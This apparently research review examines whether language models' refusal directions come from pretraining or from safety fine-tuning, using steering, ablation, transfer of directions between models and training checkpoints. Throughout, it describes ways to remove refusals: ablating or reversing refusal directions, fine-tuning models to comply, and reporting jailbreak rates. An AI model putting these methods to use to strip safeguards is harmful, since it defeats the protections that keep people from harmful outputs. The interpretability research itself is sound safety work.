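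The causal result is harder to reproduce. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. It first appeared to reverse 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in a repeat experiment that used a random direction of the same length as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed none. Across four models, refusal depended on harmfulness in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

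### A refusal direction from a model that doesn't refuse

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful instructions, using between 50 and 400 examples. The models began to answer harmful requests that weren't in the training set, but their activations at the end of the instruction still grouped with those for other harmful requests. The researchers then subtracted the mean activation for accepted harmless prompts from the mean for harmful prompts that the models now accepted. Adding this vector to the activations for harmless prompts still made the models refuse at high rates, though the effect weakened somewhat with more training examples.

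So even when a model answers both sets of prompts, the difference between its mean activations on them can be a working refusal direction in that model. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for the Dolphin models, which their developers fine-tuned to ignore safety. The researchers took a harmful-minus-harmless direction from each model and wrote it into that model's weights, which restored refusals.

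In the steering experiments on base models, the added direction may also act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues' models had received refusal training before they lost the behaviour, and their later layers may have kept a connection that a base model never had. But the result shows that a refusal direction can be derived from prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

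This result also fits the inherited-basis reading. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples changed the models' behaviour but left the direction largely in place. If fine-tuning can remove a behaviour without removing the direction, finding that direction in two related models is weak evidence that they share the behaviour.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Another way to separate refusal from harmfulness is to study refusals with a different cause. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* does this with matched sets of four prompts. In one set, a user asks how to find the phone number of a fictional character, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress, or the management office of the user's building. Models refuse the first request for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy. They answer the other two, which serve as controls.

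Subtracting each control from its refused counterpart gives one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six chat models. Since a request about a fictional character isn't harmful, this suggests that part of the safety direction reflects refusal rather than harm.

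The researchers concluded that shared templates weren't the cause of the similarity, because the controls were even more alike than the refusals (0.938 against 0.898 in Llama). But we would expect the same result if templates produced most of the similarity and the different reasons for refusing reduced it. Subtracting matched controls guards better against template effects, because it removes whatever a refused prompt and its control have in common.

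Even after the subtraction, some of the cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 could come from the difference between people and institutions. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts name a private individual and both controls name an institution, and the instructions for writing controls favoured public institutions for both kinds of refusal. Two more sets of prompts with the same change from people to institutions, but with no refusals, would show how much this difference contributes.

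The two kinds of refusal also weren't interchangeable. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

The "incompetent" refusals of LLaMA 1, a base model, look more like knowledge refusals than safety refusals. A base model could have learned to decline when it lacks an answer, and fine-tuning could have extended that response to harmful requests. Researchers could test this by computing the knowledge-refusal direction in a base model and ablating it in the chat model. If the chat model then stopped refusing harmful requests, its safety refusals would depend on something the base model had learned about declining, and harmfulness couldn't explain why the direction transferred.

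*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, which creates similarity even without a common refusal component. Suppose two sets of refused prompts have mean activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the shared harmless set has mean (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean gives the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5 even though the means of the two refused sets are orthogonal.

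Steering with the directions had similar effects despite their different angles. The researchers tested 200 prompts, 50 from each of the four groups. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% for harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. Rates this high leave almost no room for differences, but the study reports much the same trade-off at lower steering strengths. The style of the refusals varied with the direction. For instance, steering with the direction for incomplete questions usually made Gemma respond that it didn't understand.

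Ablating different directions did have different effects, stopping between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals in Qwen and between 14.1% and 39.1% in Llama. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 87.1% in Qwen and 69.5% in Llama.

If 11 different directions all cause refusal in one model, a base model's direction could cause refusal in the chat model either because it is the same as the chat model's direction or because it is one of many with that effect. Finding that ablating either direction has the same effects would be more informative.

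### Dictionaries trained on the base model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. If a dictionary trained only on a base model also reconstructs its chat model's activations well, fine-tuning may have recombined existing features instead of creating new ones.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. The share of variance that the base dictionary failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from pretraining text to chat text, but by only another 2–3% when the base model was replaced with the chat model.

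Small activation changes would produce this result regardless of what fine-tuning had taught the model. On the same text, the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for 83–87% of tokens, so a dictionary that fits one model should fit the other on most tokens.

Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity is only part of the explanation, so they separately examined the tokens where the cosine was below 0.9. There, the dictionary's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the base and chat activations, so it captured something about the chat model that the base activation lacked. Only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that existing features become active in new contexts.

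This interpretation is reasonable, but it needs a baseline. A dictionary with 65,536 directions can reconstruct many vectors that its model never produced, and because only the 100 strongest features are kept, a modest disturbance can replace some of them. Researchers could move base activations the same distance in random directions and measure both quantities again. If the dictionary reconstructed those activations equally well, good reconstruction wouldn't show that the chat model used the base model's concepts.

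Their refusal experiment used Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both lists. They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safety score after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
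|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | About 0.1 | About 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | About 0.7 | Under 5% |

The safety score, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe, was 1.0 without ablation. The chat model therefore controls refusal partly through directions that were in the base dictionary, but most of these are not the features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in the base model.

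Similar activations alone wouldn't predict such different lists, so this part of the study is more informative about repurposing than the reconstruction results are. But it is evidence against a simple version of repurposing, in which the base model's harmfulness direction becomes the refusal direction. It fits better with a version in which fine-tuning makes harmful requests activate features that previously had other functions.

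The study doesn't identify what else the features responded to in the base model. If they responded to apologies and polite refusals in pretraining text, the base model had already learned part of refusing, and fine-tuning connected that part to harmful requests. If they responded to something unrelated, fine-tuning built more of the behaviour. Looking up the pretraining passages that activate these features most strongly would help to show which is true.

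Some features may also differ between the lists because of the prompt format. The researchers took chat activations at the end of the chat template and base activations at a newline after the bare instruction. They also tested no other concept, and a direction for formality or language might drift just as much.

### Which results favour repurposing

The strongest support for the view that fine-tuning repurposes a harm-recognition direction, rather than using refusal learned in pretraining, is that chat models can recognize harm without refusing, and still recognize it after further fine-tuning removes their refusals. A base model could therefore plausibly recognize harm without having learned to refuse. This isn't decisive, because it could also have learned both. The drifting features in Gemma also favour repurposing, if the lists still differ when both models receive the same text.

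The similar steering effects of 11 directions, the overlap between knowledge and safety refusals, and the successful reconstruction of chat activations are each compatible with a base model that had a refusal mechanism and with one that didn't.

The 2024 ablation results also look more ambiguous now. Ablating a harmful-minus-harmless direction stopped the Qwen and Gemma base models from refusing, but that direction probably represents harmfulness as well as refusal. The ablation may have worked by making the requests look harmless, in which case the representation shared by the base and chat models is one of harm. The base models' selective refusals still show that harm and refusal were already connected in some way before fine-tuning, at least in models whose pretraining data contained no refusals written for chatbots, but they don't show that the chat model uses the same connection.

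Running the four-group design in a base model would address this. Researchers could ablate HR − HC and HC − BC separately, count refusals, and ask the model after each ablation whether the request could cause harm. If the model learned refusal in pretraining, ablating HR − HC should stop the refusals while the model still says the requests are harmful, and ablating the same vector in the chat model should have the same effect. If only the harmfulness direction, HC − BC, carries over to the chat model, repurposing is the better explanation.

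## Comparing models from unrelated pretraining runs

Two models from separate pretraining runs don't inherit a shared coordinate system, so in principle they are a good control for the match between a base model and its chat model. But the simplest comparison, the cosine between the two models' refusal directions, provides no information about refusal.

Each pretraining run orients its residual stream differently, so the cosine between refusal directions from unrelated models should be near 0 whether or not refusal was learned in pretraining. A low cosine therefore only measures how much of the match between refusal directions from the same run comes from sharing that run.

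### Twelve chat models from three runs

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues, directly compares models from separate pretraining runs. The researchers started with three 1-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a public collection for studying the effects of pretraining data. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens from the same dataset. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave each base model the same safety training four times, changing only the order of the examples, producing twelve chat models.

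Each model's refusal direction was computed from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, at the same layer and token position. The directions of two chat models from the same pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. For chat models from different runs, the average was −0.021, and no pair exceeded 0.046 in absolute value. In a residual stream of about 2,000 dimensions, similarities this small are no greater than expected by chance.

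The 0.947 comes from comparing two chat models, not a base model with its chat model. Fine-tuning one base model twice on the same examples produced almost the same refusal direction both times. That would happen if the base model already had the direction, but also if training on the same examples changed the same starting weights in the same way.

McCann (2026), whom Chang and colleagues cite, reported that unrotated steering vectors had the opposite of their intended effect in base models from separate runs of Pythia-70m. Chang and colleagues looked for such a reversal in their ablation experiments and didn't find one.

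### Starting again from the same seed

Two runs might share coordinates if they started from the same initial weights or saw the same data in the same order. To study this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the three base models twice more from its original seed. They also trained two partial reruns, each with the initial weights of one base model and the data order of another.

Even with the same seed, a rerun doesn't reproduce the original, because graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies slightly between runs. In a short test, two runs with identical settings differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. The final weights of a full rerun had a cosine similarity of only 0.110 with the original's, compared with 0.0004 for two runs from different seeds.

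This makes it unlikely that identical starting points keep two runs fully aligned, but we still don't know the cosine between their refusal directions. A weight cosine averages over every matrix in the model, and the few that matter for refusal could have stayed more alike than the rest. The direct test is to compute the refusal directions in the original and the reruns and compare them without rotation. If sharing only the initial weights raised the cosine and sharing only the data order didn't, that would show that the initial weights determine the coordinates.

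The behaviour of the reruns' chat models is clearer. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to bypass refusals) and correlated the models' non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two chat models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
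| Only the initial weights | 0.822 |
| Only the data order | 0.822 |
| Only the dataset | 0.814 |

Among the models used for the partial reruns, pairs that shared neither initial weights nor data order had a correlation of 0.823, so sharing only one of the two did not detectably raise the correlation. Similarity in behaviour, at least, depends far more on coming from the same run than on starting with the same settings.

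### Fitting a rotation between two runs

To compare directions across runs, researchers first have to align the models' coordinates, usually with an orthogonal Procrustes map. The donor is the model that supplies the direction, and the target is the model that receives it.

1. Give both models the same texts and record their activations, with one row for each token. Call the donor's table X and the target's Y.
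2. Subtract the average row from each table.
3. Compute M = XᵀY, which records how strongly each donor coordinate varies with each target coordinate.
4. Split M into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations (reflections allowed), and Σ is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries.
5. Discard Σ and set Q = UVᵀ. The donor's refusal direction r, written as a row, becomes rQ in the target.

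This Q gives the smallest total squared distance between the rotated donor activations and the target's. Because a rotation preserves lengths,

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀM)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The best Q therefore makes tr(QᵀM) as large as possible. Substituting for M turns this into tr(ΣVᵀQᵀU). The product VᵀQᵀU is itself a rotation, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. All of them equal 1 when Q = UVᵀ.

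For example, suppose the donor's activations on four texts are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the target's on the same texts are (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The rows of M are then (0, 8) and (−2, 0), and the rows of Q are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so Q is a quarter turn. If the donor's refusal direction is (1, 0), the target's should be (0, 1). Ablating (1, 0) from the target without rotating it first would remove the wrong coordinate.

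### How a flexible map can construct the answer

A linear map that can stretch and shear as well as rotate would fit the target's activations more closely than a rotation alone. But it can also learn the target's refusal direction from those activations, which would make the direction appear to have transferred from the donor.

Suppose the donor model never learned to refuse. Its first coordinate separates harmful from harmless requests, and its second measures how apologetic a text is. The target model uses the same two coordinates, but in it harmful requests also raise the second coordinate, and that increase makes the model refuse.

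| Text | Donor | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Harmless request | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Apologetic text | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Blunt text | (0, −5) | (0, −5) |

An unrestricted linear map fits all four rows perfectly by sending (1, 0) to (1, 1). Ablating (1, 1) from the target's harmful activation leaves (0, 0), and the target stops refusing. The donor then appears to have a refusal direction, though it has only a harmfulness direction.

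A rotation can't turn the harmful request towards (1, 1) without also turning the apologetic and blunt texts away from their correct places, so the best rotation turns everything by only about 2° and maps (1, 0) to (1.00, 0.04). Ablating that direction leaves the target's second coordinate at 0.96, so the target still refuses.

But the rotation gives the right answer here only because the fit includes the apologetic and blunt texts. If we fit it to the two requests alone, it also sends (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, 1). A rotation can turn any one direction onto any other, and in 2,000 dimensions it has about 2 million adjustable numbers, half as many as an unrestricted linear map. Its advantage is that it must preserve every length and angle, but that only helps if the fit includes plenty of material unrelated to refusal.

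### Carrying refusal between runs

Chang and colleagues used such a rotation to carry refusal directions between their twelve chat models. For each target, the donor was a chat model from another run that had received its safety training in the same order. They removed the carried direction from every matrix that writes to the target's residual stream and measured how often the target failed to refuse plain harmful requests. On average, this rate rose from 0.26 to 0.94 when they ablated the target's own direction. They divided the rise from each substitute direction by the rise from the target's own:

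share = (rate after ablating the substitute − rate before) / (rate after ablating own direction − rate before)

In one model, for instance, ablating the model's own direction raised the rate from 0.234 to 0.954. Ablating a rotated direction produced a 0.787 share of that increase, which brought the rate to about 0.80.

| Direction ablated | Mean share | Range |
|---|---|---|
| From the same run, not rotated | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
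| From another run, not rotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| From another run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| From another run, rotated with a map fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |
| Random direction (three targets only) | 0.031 | 0.010 to 0.048 |

A refusal direction from another pretraining run has no effect on the target model, but after a rotation it works almost as well as the target's own direction. Refusal directions from two runs can therefore have a cosine similarity near 0 and still play nearly the same role in their own models.

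Before the experiment, the researchers decided that a transfer would count as a success if its share was at least 0.5 and at least 0.3 above that of the mismatched map. Eleven of the twelve targets met this standard, and the twelfth had a share of 0.427. When the researchers refitted the map after putting every coordinate on the same scale, that target rose to 1.050, but another fell to 0.515, only 0.23 above its mismatched control. Since changing the fitting procedure was enough to make the first target succeed, its earlier failure probably had more to do with the map than with how the model refuses.

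### What the map saw

The researchers fitted the map on 512 instructions that they had not used to compute the directions. Half of these instructions were harmful. They paired the two models' activations at every token position except the first, which gave 12,691 rows. About half of the rows came from chat-template tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

For the four targets from one of the runs, the rotated direction had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with the target's own direction when the fit included the template tokens, but only 0.12 to 0.30 when it left them out.

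The harmless explanation is that all twelve models' refusal directions came from template positions, and a map fitted without activations from those positions may not capture how that part of the space is oriented. The more troubling explanation is that fitting the map at template tokens builds in the alignment. At those tokens, a chat model has read the whole request and is about to refuse or answer, so activations from harmful and harmless requests reflect both models' refusals. The map can then improve its fit by turning one model's refusal onto the other's, as in the two-request version of the example. Fitting the map on template tokens from harmless requests alone would separate the two explanations. If the alignment stayed above 0.9, it would not depend on including refusals of harmful requests in the fit.

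The mismatched map doesn't rule out the second explanation. It pairs the donor's activations on one prompt with the target's on another. If it also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, it can't capture the difference between the two classes either. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within each class, so that the map could still capture which activations came from harmful prompts, but not which specific prompt produced them. If directions carried by that map also removed refusals, the successful transfers would show little more than that both models separate the two classes.

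The random direction is a weak control here too, because ablating it probably removes little. A better control would be to ablate other directions, such as the one that separates formal from casual requests, after transferring them with the correctly fitted map.

These are also the transfers in which a higher cosine didn't mean a larger effect. Three targets with cosines near 0.5 had shares of 0.90 to 1.20, while three with cosines above 0.9 had shares of 0.59 to 0.79. A ceiling effect could explain part of this, since ablating the target's own direction stops nearly all refusals and a partly aligned direction could do the same. But it can't explain why well-aligned directions did worse. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can transport the donor's direction, but they don't conclude that the result is the target's own direction.

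### Comparing runs without a map

Comparing projections avoids the fitting problem. A prompt's projection onto a model's own refusal direction is a single number, so researchers can correlate these numbers between two models across prompts, even if the models use different coordinates.

Chang and colleagues took this further with 12 ordered pairs of chat models from different runs. As one model generated responses, they edited it along only its own direction so that each prompt's standardized projection matched the other model's projection for the same prompt. In the first three pairs, the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Over all 12 pairs, the edit closed 49% of the gap between the original correlation and the correlation between two chat models from the same run. When they assigned the projections to the wrong prompts, the two models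 became less alike than before the edit.

Refusal directions in different runs serve a similar function, and how strongly each prompt activates them partly explains why some jailbreaks succeed and others fail. The map used in the rotated ablations could have produced those results itself, but this result can't be explained that way.

A high correlation between models' projections doesn't necessarily show that the models share a representation of harm. As a comparison, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness. In most of the 25 datasets they tested, the projections of chat models from unrelated runs had a correlation of about 0.99, but the direction mostly reflected how the instruction ended. Of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless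 ones. In 71 of 75 runs, the identity of the last token explained 97–99% of the variation in the projections.

After the researchers subtracted the average projection for each final token, the correlation fell to 0.74, about the same as for the refusal direction. Anyone who computes a harmfulness direction at the end of an instruction should therefore use prompts that end the same way in both sets, because otherwise even a perfect correlation between a base model and a chat model could reflect punctuation rather than harmfulness.

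### Transfer between architectures

Two other studies from 2026 transferred refusal directions between models that differ in architecture as well as in training. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied both transformers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that passes information between tokens through a running internal state instead of attention. They took the directions from each layer's output before it is added to the residual stream, because directions estimated in the stream worked badly in their steering tests.

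Their best evidence for a shared representation is a classifier that they trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts in a transformer and then rotated into Falcon-Mamba. It did as well there as Falcon-Mamba's own classifier (both had an AUC of 1.00). On the hardest category of prompts, which they had left out of training, it scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. With a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, the AUC fell to 0.33. This is good evidence that the two models represent harm with a similar geometry, but the classifier learned to detect harmful requests, not refusals. The result therefore fits the view that fine-tuning repurposed a representation of harm at least as well as the view that the models learned refusal in pretraining.

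They also mapped refusal directions from one model into another and ablated them there. In six such transfers, this raised the share of harmful requests that the target model answered about as much as ablating its own refusal direction did. The set-up they describe uses a ridge-regularized linear map, which is flexible enough to construct the target's direction. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that risk. The more reliable evidence is their report that a rotation also transfers the causal effect, though more weakly into some architectures.

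Their random control doesn't solve the problem of the flexible map. They passed a random donor direction through the map, then removed any component along the target's refusal direction to keep refusal from leaking into the control. But the control needs to measure that leakage. If the map turns many different donor directions towards the target's refusal direction, a control with that component removed can't show it.

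Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, transferred a refusal direction from a donor model to a target model without fitting a map to activations. He computed directions for the same 20 concepts in both models, using 50 prompts for each concept. He then expressed the donor's refusal direction as a weighted sum of its concept directions and applied the same weights to the target's concept directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor's refusal direction is 0.6 times its deception direction plus 0.3 times its legal language direction. The target's refusal direction would then be the same combination of its own deception and legal language directions.

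This procedure uses no harmful prompts or refusals from the target, an advantage over a map fitted on harmful requests. It lowered the refusal rate of Ministral-3-14B from 0.98 to 0.02 with Qwen3-VL-2B as the donor, and that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.99 to 0.05 with Ministral-3-3B as the donor.

One reason for caution is that "safety flagging" was among the concepts that contributed most to the refusal direction, and the target model's direction for that concept may already contain much of the target's refusal direction. Repeating the transfer without this concept would show how much the result depends on it. Another reason is that the edit used a strength of 2. A strength of 1 removes a component completely, so a strength of 2 reverses its sign, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on one of the eight pairs, because it involves an "anonymized internal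 research model".

Cristofano used three useful controls: random vectors of equal length, a scrambled matching of layers, and a mathematics direction carried over in the same way. He reports that the effect is specific to refusal. The mathematics control is especially relevant because it tests whether carrying over an unrelated concept would also reduce refusals. However, it covers only one such concept, and a concept closer to refusal, such as politeness, would be a harder test.

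### Why these transfers don't date refusal

All twelve of Chang and colleagues' chat models received refusal training on the same examples. If the models learned to refuse in the same way during pretraining, a rotation should map one model's refusal direction onto another's. But it should also do so if each model learned to refuse from scratch during fine-tuning, since training on the same examples could produce similar arrangements of concepts in models with different coordinates. The transfers between architectures have the same limitation, because they use chat models as both source and target.

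Models from unrelated pretraining runs may well resemble each other because they learned the same lessons from safety data, which had a large effect on what these models refused. Chang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the three base models with safety data from other public sources. Non-refusal rates had a correlation of only 0.558 between two chat models from the same run, one trained on the original safety data and the other on the new data, compared with 0.788 between two chat models from different runs that were both trained on the new data. Changing the safety data therefore made more difference than changing the pretraining run. The gap came almost entirely from one of the two sources of jailbreak prompts, and the original safety data included training examples from that source.

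Researchers could also run a stricter transfer test by transferring refusal directions between chat models that differ in both their pretraining run and their safety data. If the shares stayed near 0.9, identical safety examples couldn't explain the result, though the models would still have learned to refuse before the comparison.

### An experiment between two base models

To find out what existed before fine-tuning, researchers need a target model that has not been fine-tuned. They could use two unrelated base models, A and B, and a chat model fine-tuned from A.

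1. Fit a rotation between base model A and base model B, using ordinary text and harmless requests. Include the prompt format in which the refusal direction will be used, but no harmful requests or refusals.
2. Compute the refusal direction in A's chat model. It uses A's coordinates, so the same rotation applies to it.
3. Carry the direction into base model B. Measure whether B's activations for harmful and harmless requests separate along it, whether ablating it stops the refusals that B produces unaided, and whether adding it causes refusals.
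4. Try the unrotated direction in base model A, and B's own direction in B, for comparison.
5. Repeat all of this for control concepts, using the same rotation.

Base model B has never had refusal training, and it didn't inherit its coordinates from A. Refusal training in A's chat model can't have influenced the map, because the map was fitted without that model. If the direction carried over from A works in B, pretraining alone must have given B something that corresponds to it.

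The control concepts show how much a direction loses on the way. Suppose ablating the chat direction removes 80% of the refusals in base model A, and control directions keep 90% of their effect when carried from A to B. If B refuses by the same mechanism as A, the carried direction should remove about 72% of its refusals. Removing 70% would be a success and removing 10% a clear failure, although without the controls we might have blamed the 10% on a poor map. (All of these figures are invented.)

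| Result in base model B | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The carried direction stops B's own refusals about as well as the controls predict | Both runs learned a similar refusal mechanism in pretraining, and the chat model uses it |
| Harmful and harmless requests separate along the carried direction, but ablating it leaves B's refusals in place | Both runs learned to represent harm, and fine-tuning connected it to refusal |
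| The direction works in A but not in B, while the controls work in both | The match within run A depended on something particular to that run |
| Neither refusal nor the controls carry over | The map failed, and the experiment says nothing about refusal |

Good controls would include a habit that only fine-tuning teaches, such as the chat model's usual layout for answers. Adding the direction for that habit to base model B shouldn't have a specific effect. If it reliably produced the layout anyway, causing refusals by steering would be weak evidence that B had learned to refuse. Computing separate directions for refusal and harmfulness, from prompts sorted by whether the model refused them, would also keep the first two outcomes from being confused.

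The experiment needs no new pretraining or fine-tuning, because DataDecide's base models and the weights of Chang and colleagues' chat models are public. Three runs from one dataset give six ordered pairs of base models to test, and repeating the test on the other 24 datasets would show whether the result depends on the pretraining text. The main practical risk is that base models with 1 billion parameters may refuse too rarely for the ablation test, so the first step is to measure how often each one refuses unaided.

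## Changing the training to test where the direction comes from

Transferring a refusal direction between two base models could show that both learned something similar in pretraining, but not which part of the training produced it. All comparisons between finished models have this limit. A chat model has been through both pretraining and fine-tuning, and either stage could have produced a direction with the same cosines and effects. To find out which stage did, researchers have to change one part of the training, keep the rest the same, and see whether the direction changes.

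An experiment that changes the training can show when a model learned a capability, because it controls what the model had a chance to learn. If a base model never had a behaviour, a direction for that behaviour taken from a fine-tuned copy can't show that the behaviour came from pretraining, however well the direction transfers. If removing some kind of text from pretraining stops the direction from forming, the model needed that text to form it.

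### Checkpoints from a single model

The easiest way to narrow down when a refusal direction formed is to compare copies of one model saved at different stages of training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) did this with OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has released the base model and the checkpoints saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning. At each stage, Labunets computed refusal directions using 60 harmful prompts and measured how much ablating the directions lowered the refusal rate.

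The base model rarely refused, and ablating its direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablating its direction reduced refusals, though less effectively than at the later checkpoints. The SFT direction was already close to the final model's across the layers, while the base model's was not. So the direction that controls refusal in this model appeared between the end of pretraining and the end of SFT, and later training mostly preserved it.

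This fits the view that SFT built the direction, but it doesn't rule out a refusal mechanism in the base model. The base model rarely refused, so ablation had few refusals to remove, and a different prompt might have made it refuse more often, as one did with Pythia. Labunets acknowledges that the base model could have a mechanism that the difference in means misses. The released checkpoints also differ in data, objectives and number of training steps, so comparing them shows when the direction appeared but not which difference produced it.

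Saving checkpoints throughout SFT would provide more information than saving only one at the end. Fine-tuning adds a change Δ to the base model's direction. Let ρ be the size of Δ relative to that direction, and φ the angle between them. If SFT strengthens a direction already in the base model, φ should stay small while ρ grows along with the refusal rate. If SFT builds a new direction, φ should be near 90° from the start, and the cosine between the fine-tuned and base directions should fall as refusals increase.

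### How refusal training could create a direction

Labunets also proposes an explanation for how SFT creates the direction. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it gives a token a higher probability when the last layer's activation lies further along that token's vector. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal that begins with token r. The change in the activation that would most quickly make r more likely is

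pull = w_r − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the output vector for token k and p_k is the probability that the model currently gives it. The activation is pulled towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average output vector of the tokens that the model expected.

In a simplified example, a model has three possible opening words, with output vectors (2, 0, 0) for "I", (0, 2, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 0, 2) for "Unfortunately". For each of two harmful requests, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, so the average output vector is (0.2, 1.6, 0.2). If both training refusals begin with "I", the pull on the activation for each request is the vector for "I" minus this average, or (1.8, −1.6, −0.2). Training on many such examples moves the activations for all harmful requests the same way, and the average difference between these activations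 and those for harmless requests becomes a refusal direction.

If the second refusal begins with "Unfortunately" instead, its pull is (−0.2, −1.6, 1.8), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the first. The average of the two pulls is (0.8, −1.6, 0.8). Ablating this average from the first pull leaves (1, 0, −1), which still favours "I" over "Sure". When both refusals begin with "I", ablating their average leaves nothing. Training on refusals with varied openings should therefore make refusal harder to remove by ablating a single direction.

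Training can't move an activation directly, however. It changes the weights, and the weights change the activation. For one small training step, the result is approximately

change in activation = η J Jᵀ × pull

where η is the step size and J records how much each part of the activation responds to each weight. In an earlier layer, the pull also has to pass back through all the later layers. J, the later layers and the output vectors all come from the existing network, which at the start of SFT is the one that pretraining built. If J Jᵀ multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 1, for example, a pull of (1, 1) moves the activation along (9, 1).

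SFT can therefore create a new direction from parts inherited from the base model. Harmful requests may not have moved activations along this direction before SFT, but the base model already had the output vector for "I" and the layers that turn activations into words, and fine-tuning may barely change either. Adding the direction to the base model could then make "I" more likely and start a refusal, so backward transfer would succeed even though SFT had created the direction.

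Labunets tested the account by taking single training steps on harmful prompts, with refusals, compliant answers or random English words as the target responses. Training towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while training towards the other two moved them the opposite way. This was clearest at layer 7 of 16, where the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven sets of prompts.

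But these steps started from the finished chat model, which already gave "I" a high probability as the first word after a harmful request. Training it to start with almost any other word lowers that probability, so we would expect movement against the refusal direction wherever that direction came from. Taking the same steps from the base model, before any refusal training, would be a better test. If they predicted the direction that SFT later produced, that would support the claim that refusal training created it. The calculation also covers only the first token of each response and only supervised training, so it doesn't explain what preference training does.

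Labunets's fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the training examples shape the direction. Labunets trained versions of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16). To compare the models at similar refusal rates, Labunets used the first checkpoint at which each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more first tokens, the activations for refused questions spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. When Labunets followed two of the models through training, ablation reduced the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 with 16.

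The effect of ablation peaked early and then declined as training continued, so the results depend on the choice of checkpoint. The set of forty questions is also small. The experiment shows that the wording of refusals affects how a model arranges them internally, but the model could already refuse harmful requests before it learned to refuse chemistry, so it may have extended an old refusal mechanism to a new topic.

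### One base model, several kinds of fine-tuning

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared refusal training on plain answers, on answers preceded by reasoning, and on preferences. The three methods produced different refusal directions, and the distances between them varied by layer. If the base model had already contained a finished refusal direction, all three should have ended up near it. In Gemma-2-9B, the three directions partly converged again in layers 13 to 21. After that, the cosine similarity between the plain-answer and preference directions fell slowly, from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen3-8B, only the plain-answer and preference directions converged again, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the least convergence.

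The study attributes these differences to the training method and not just the data. Differences in the prompts can't explain the main pattern, because training on plain answers and preference training produced the more similar directions despite using different prompts. Preference training used 11,179 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, while the other two methods used the same 20,000 prompts.

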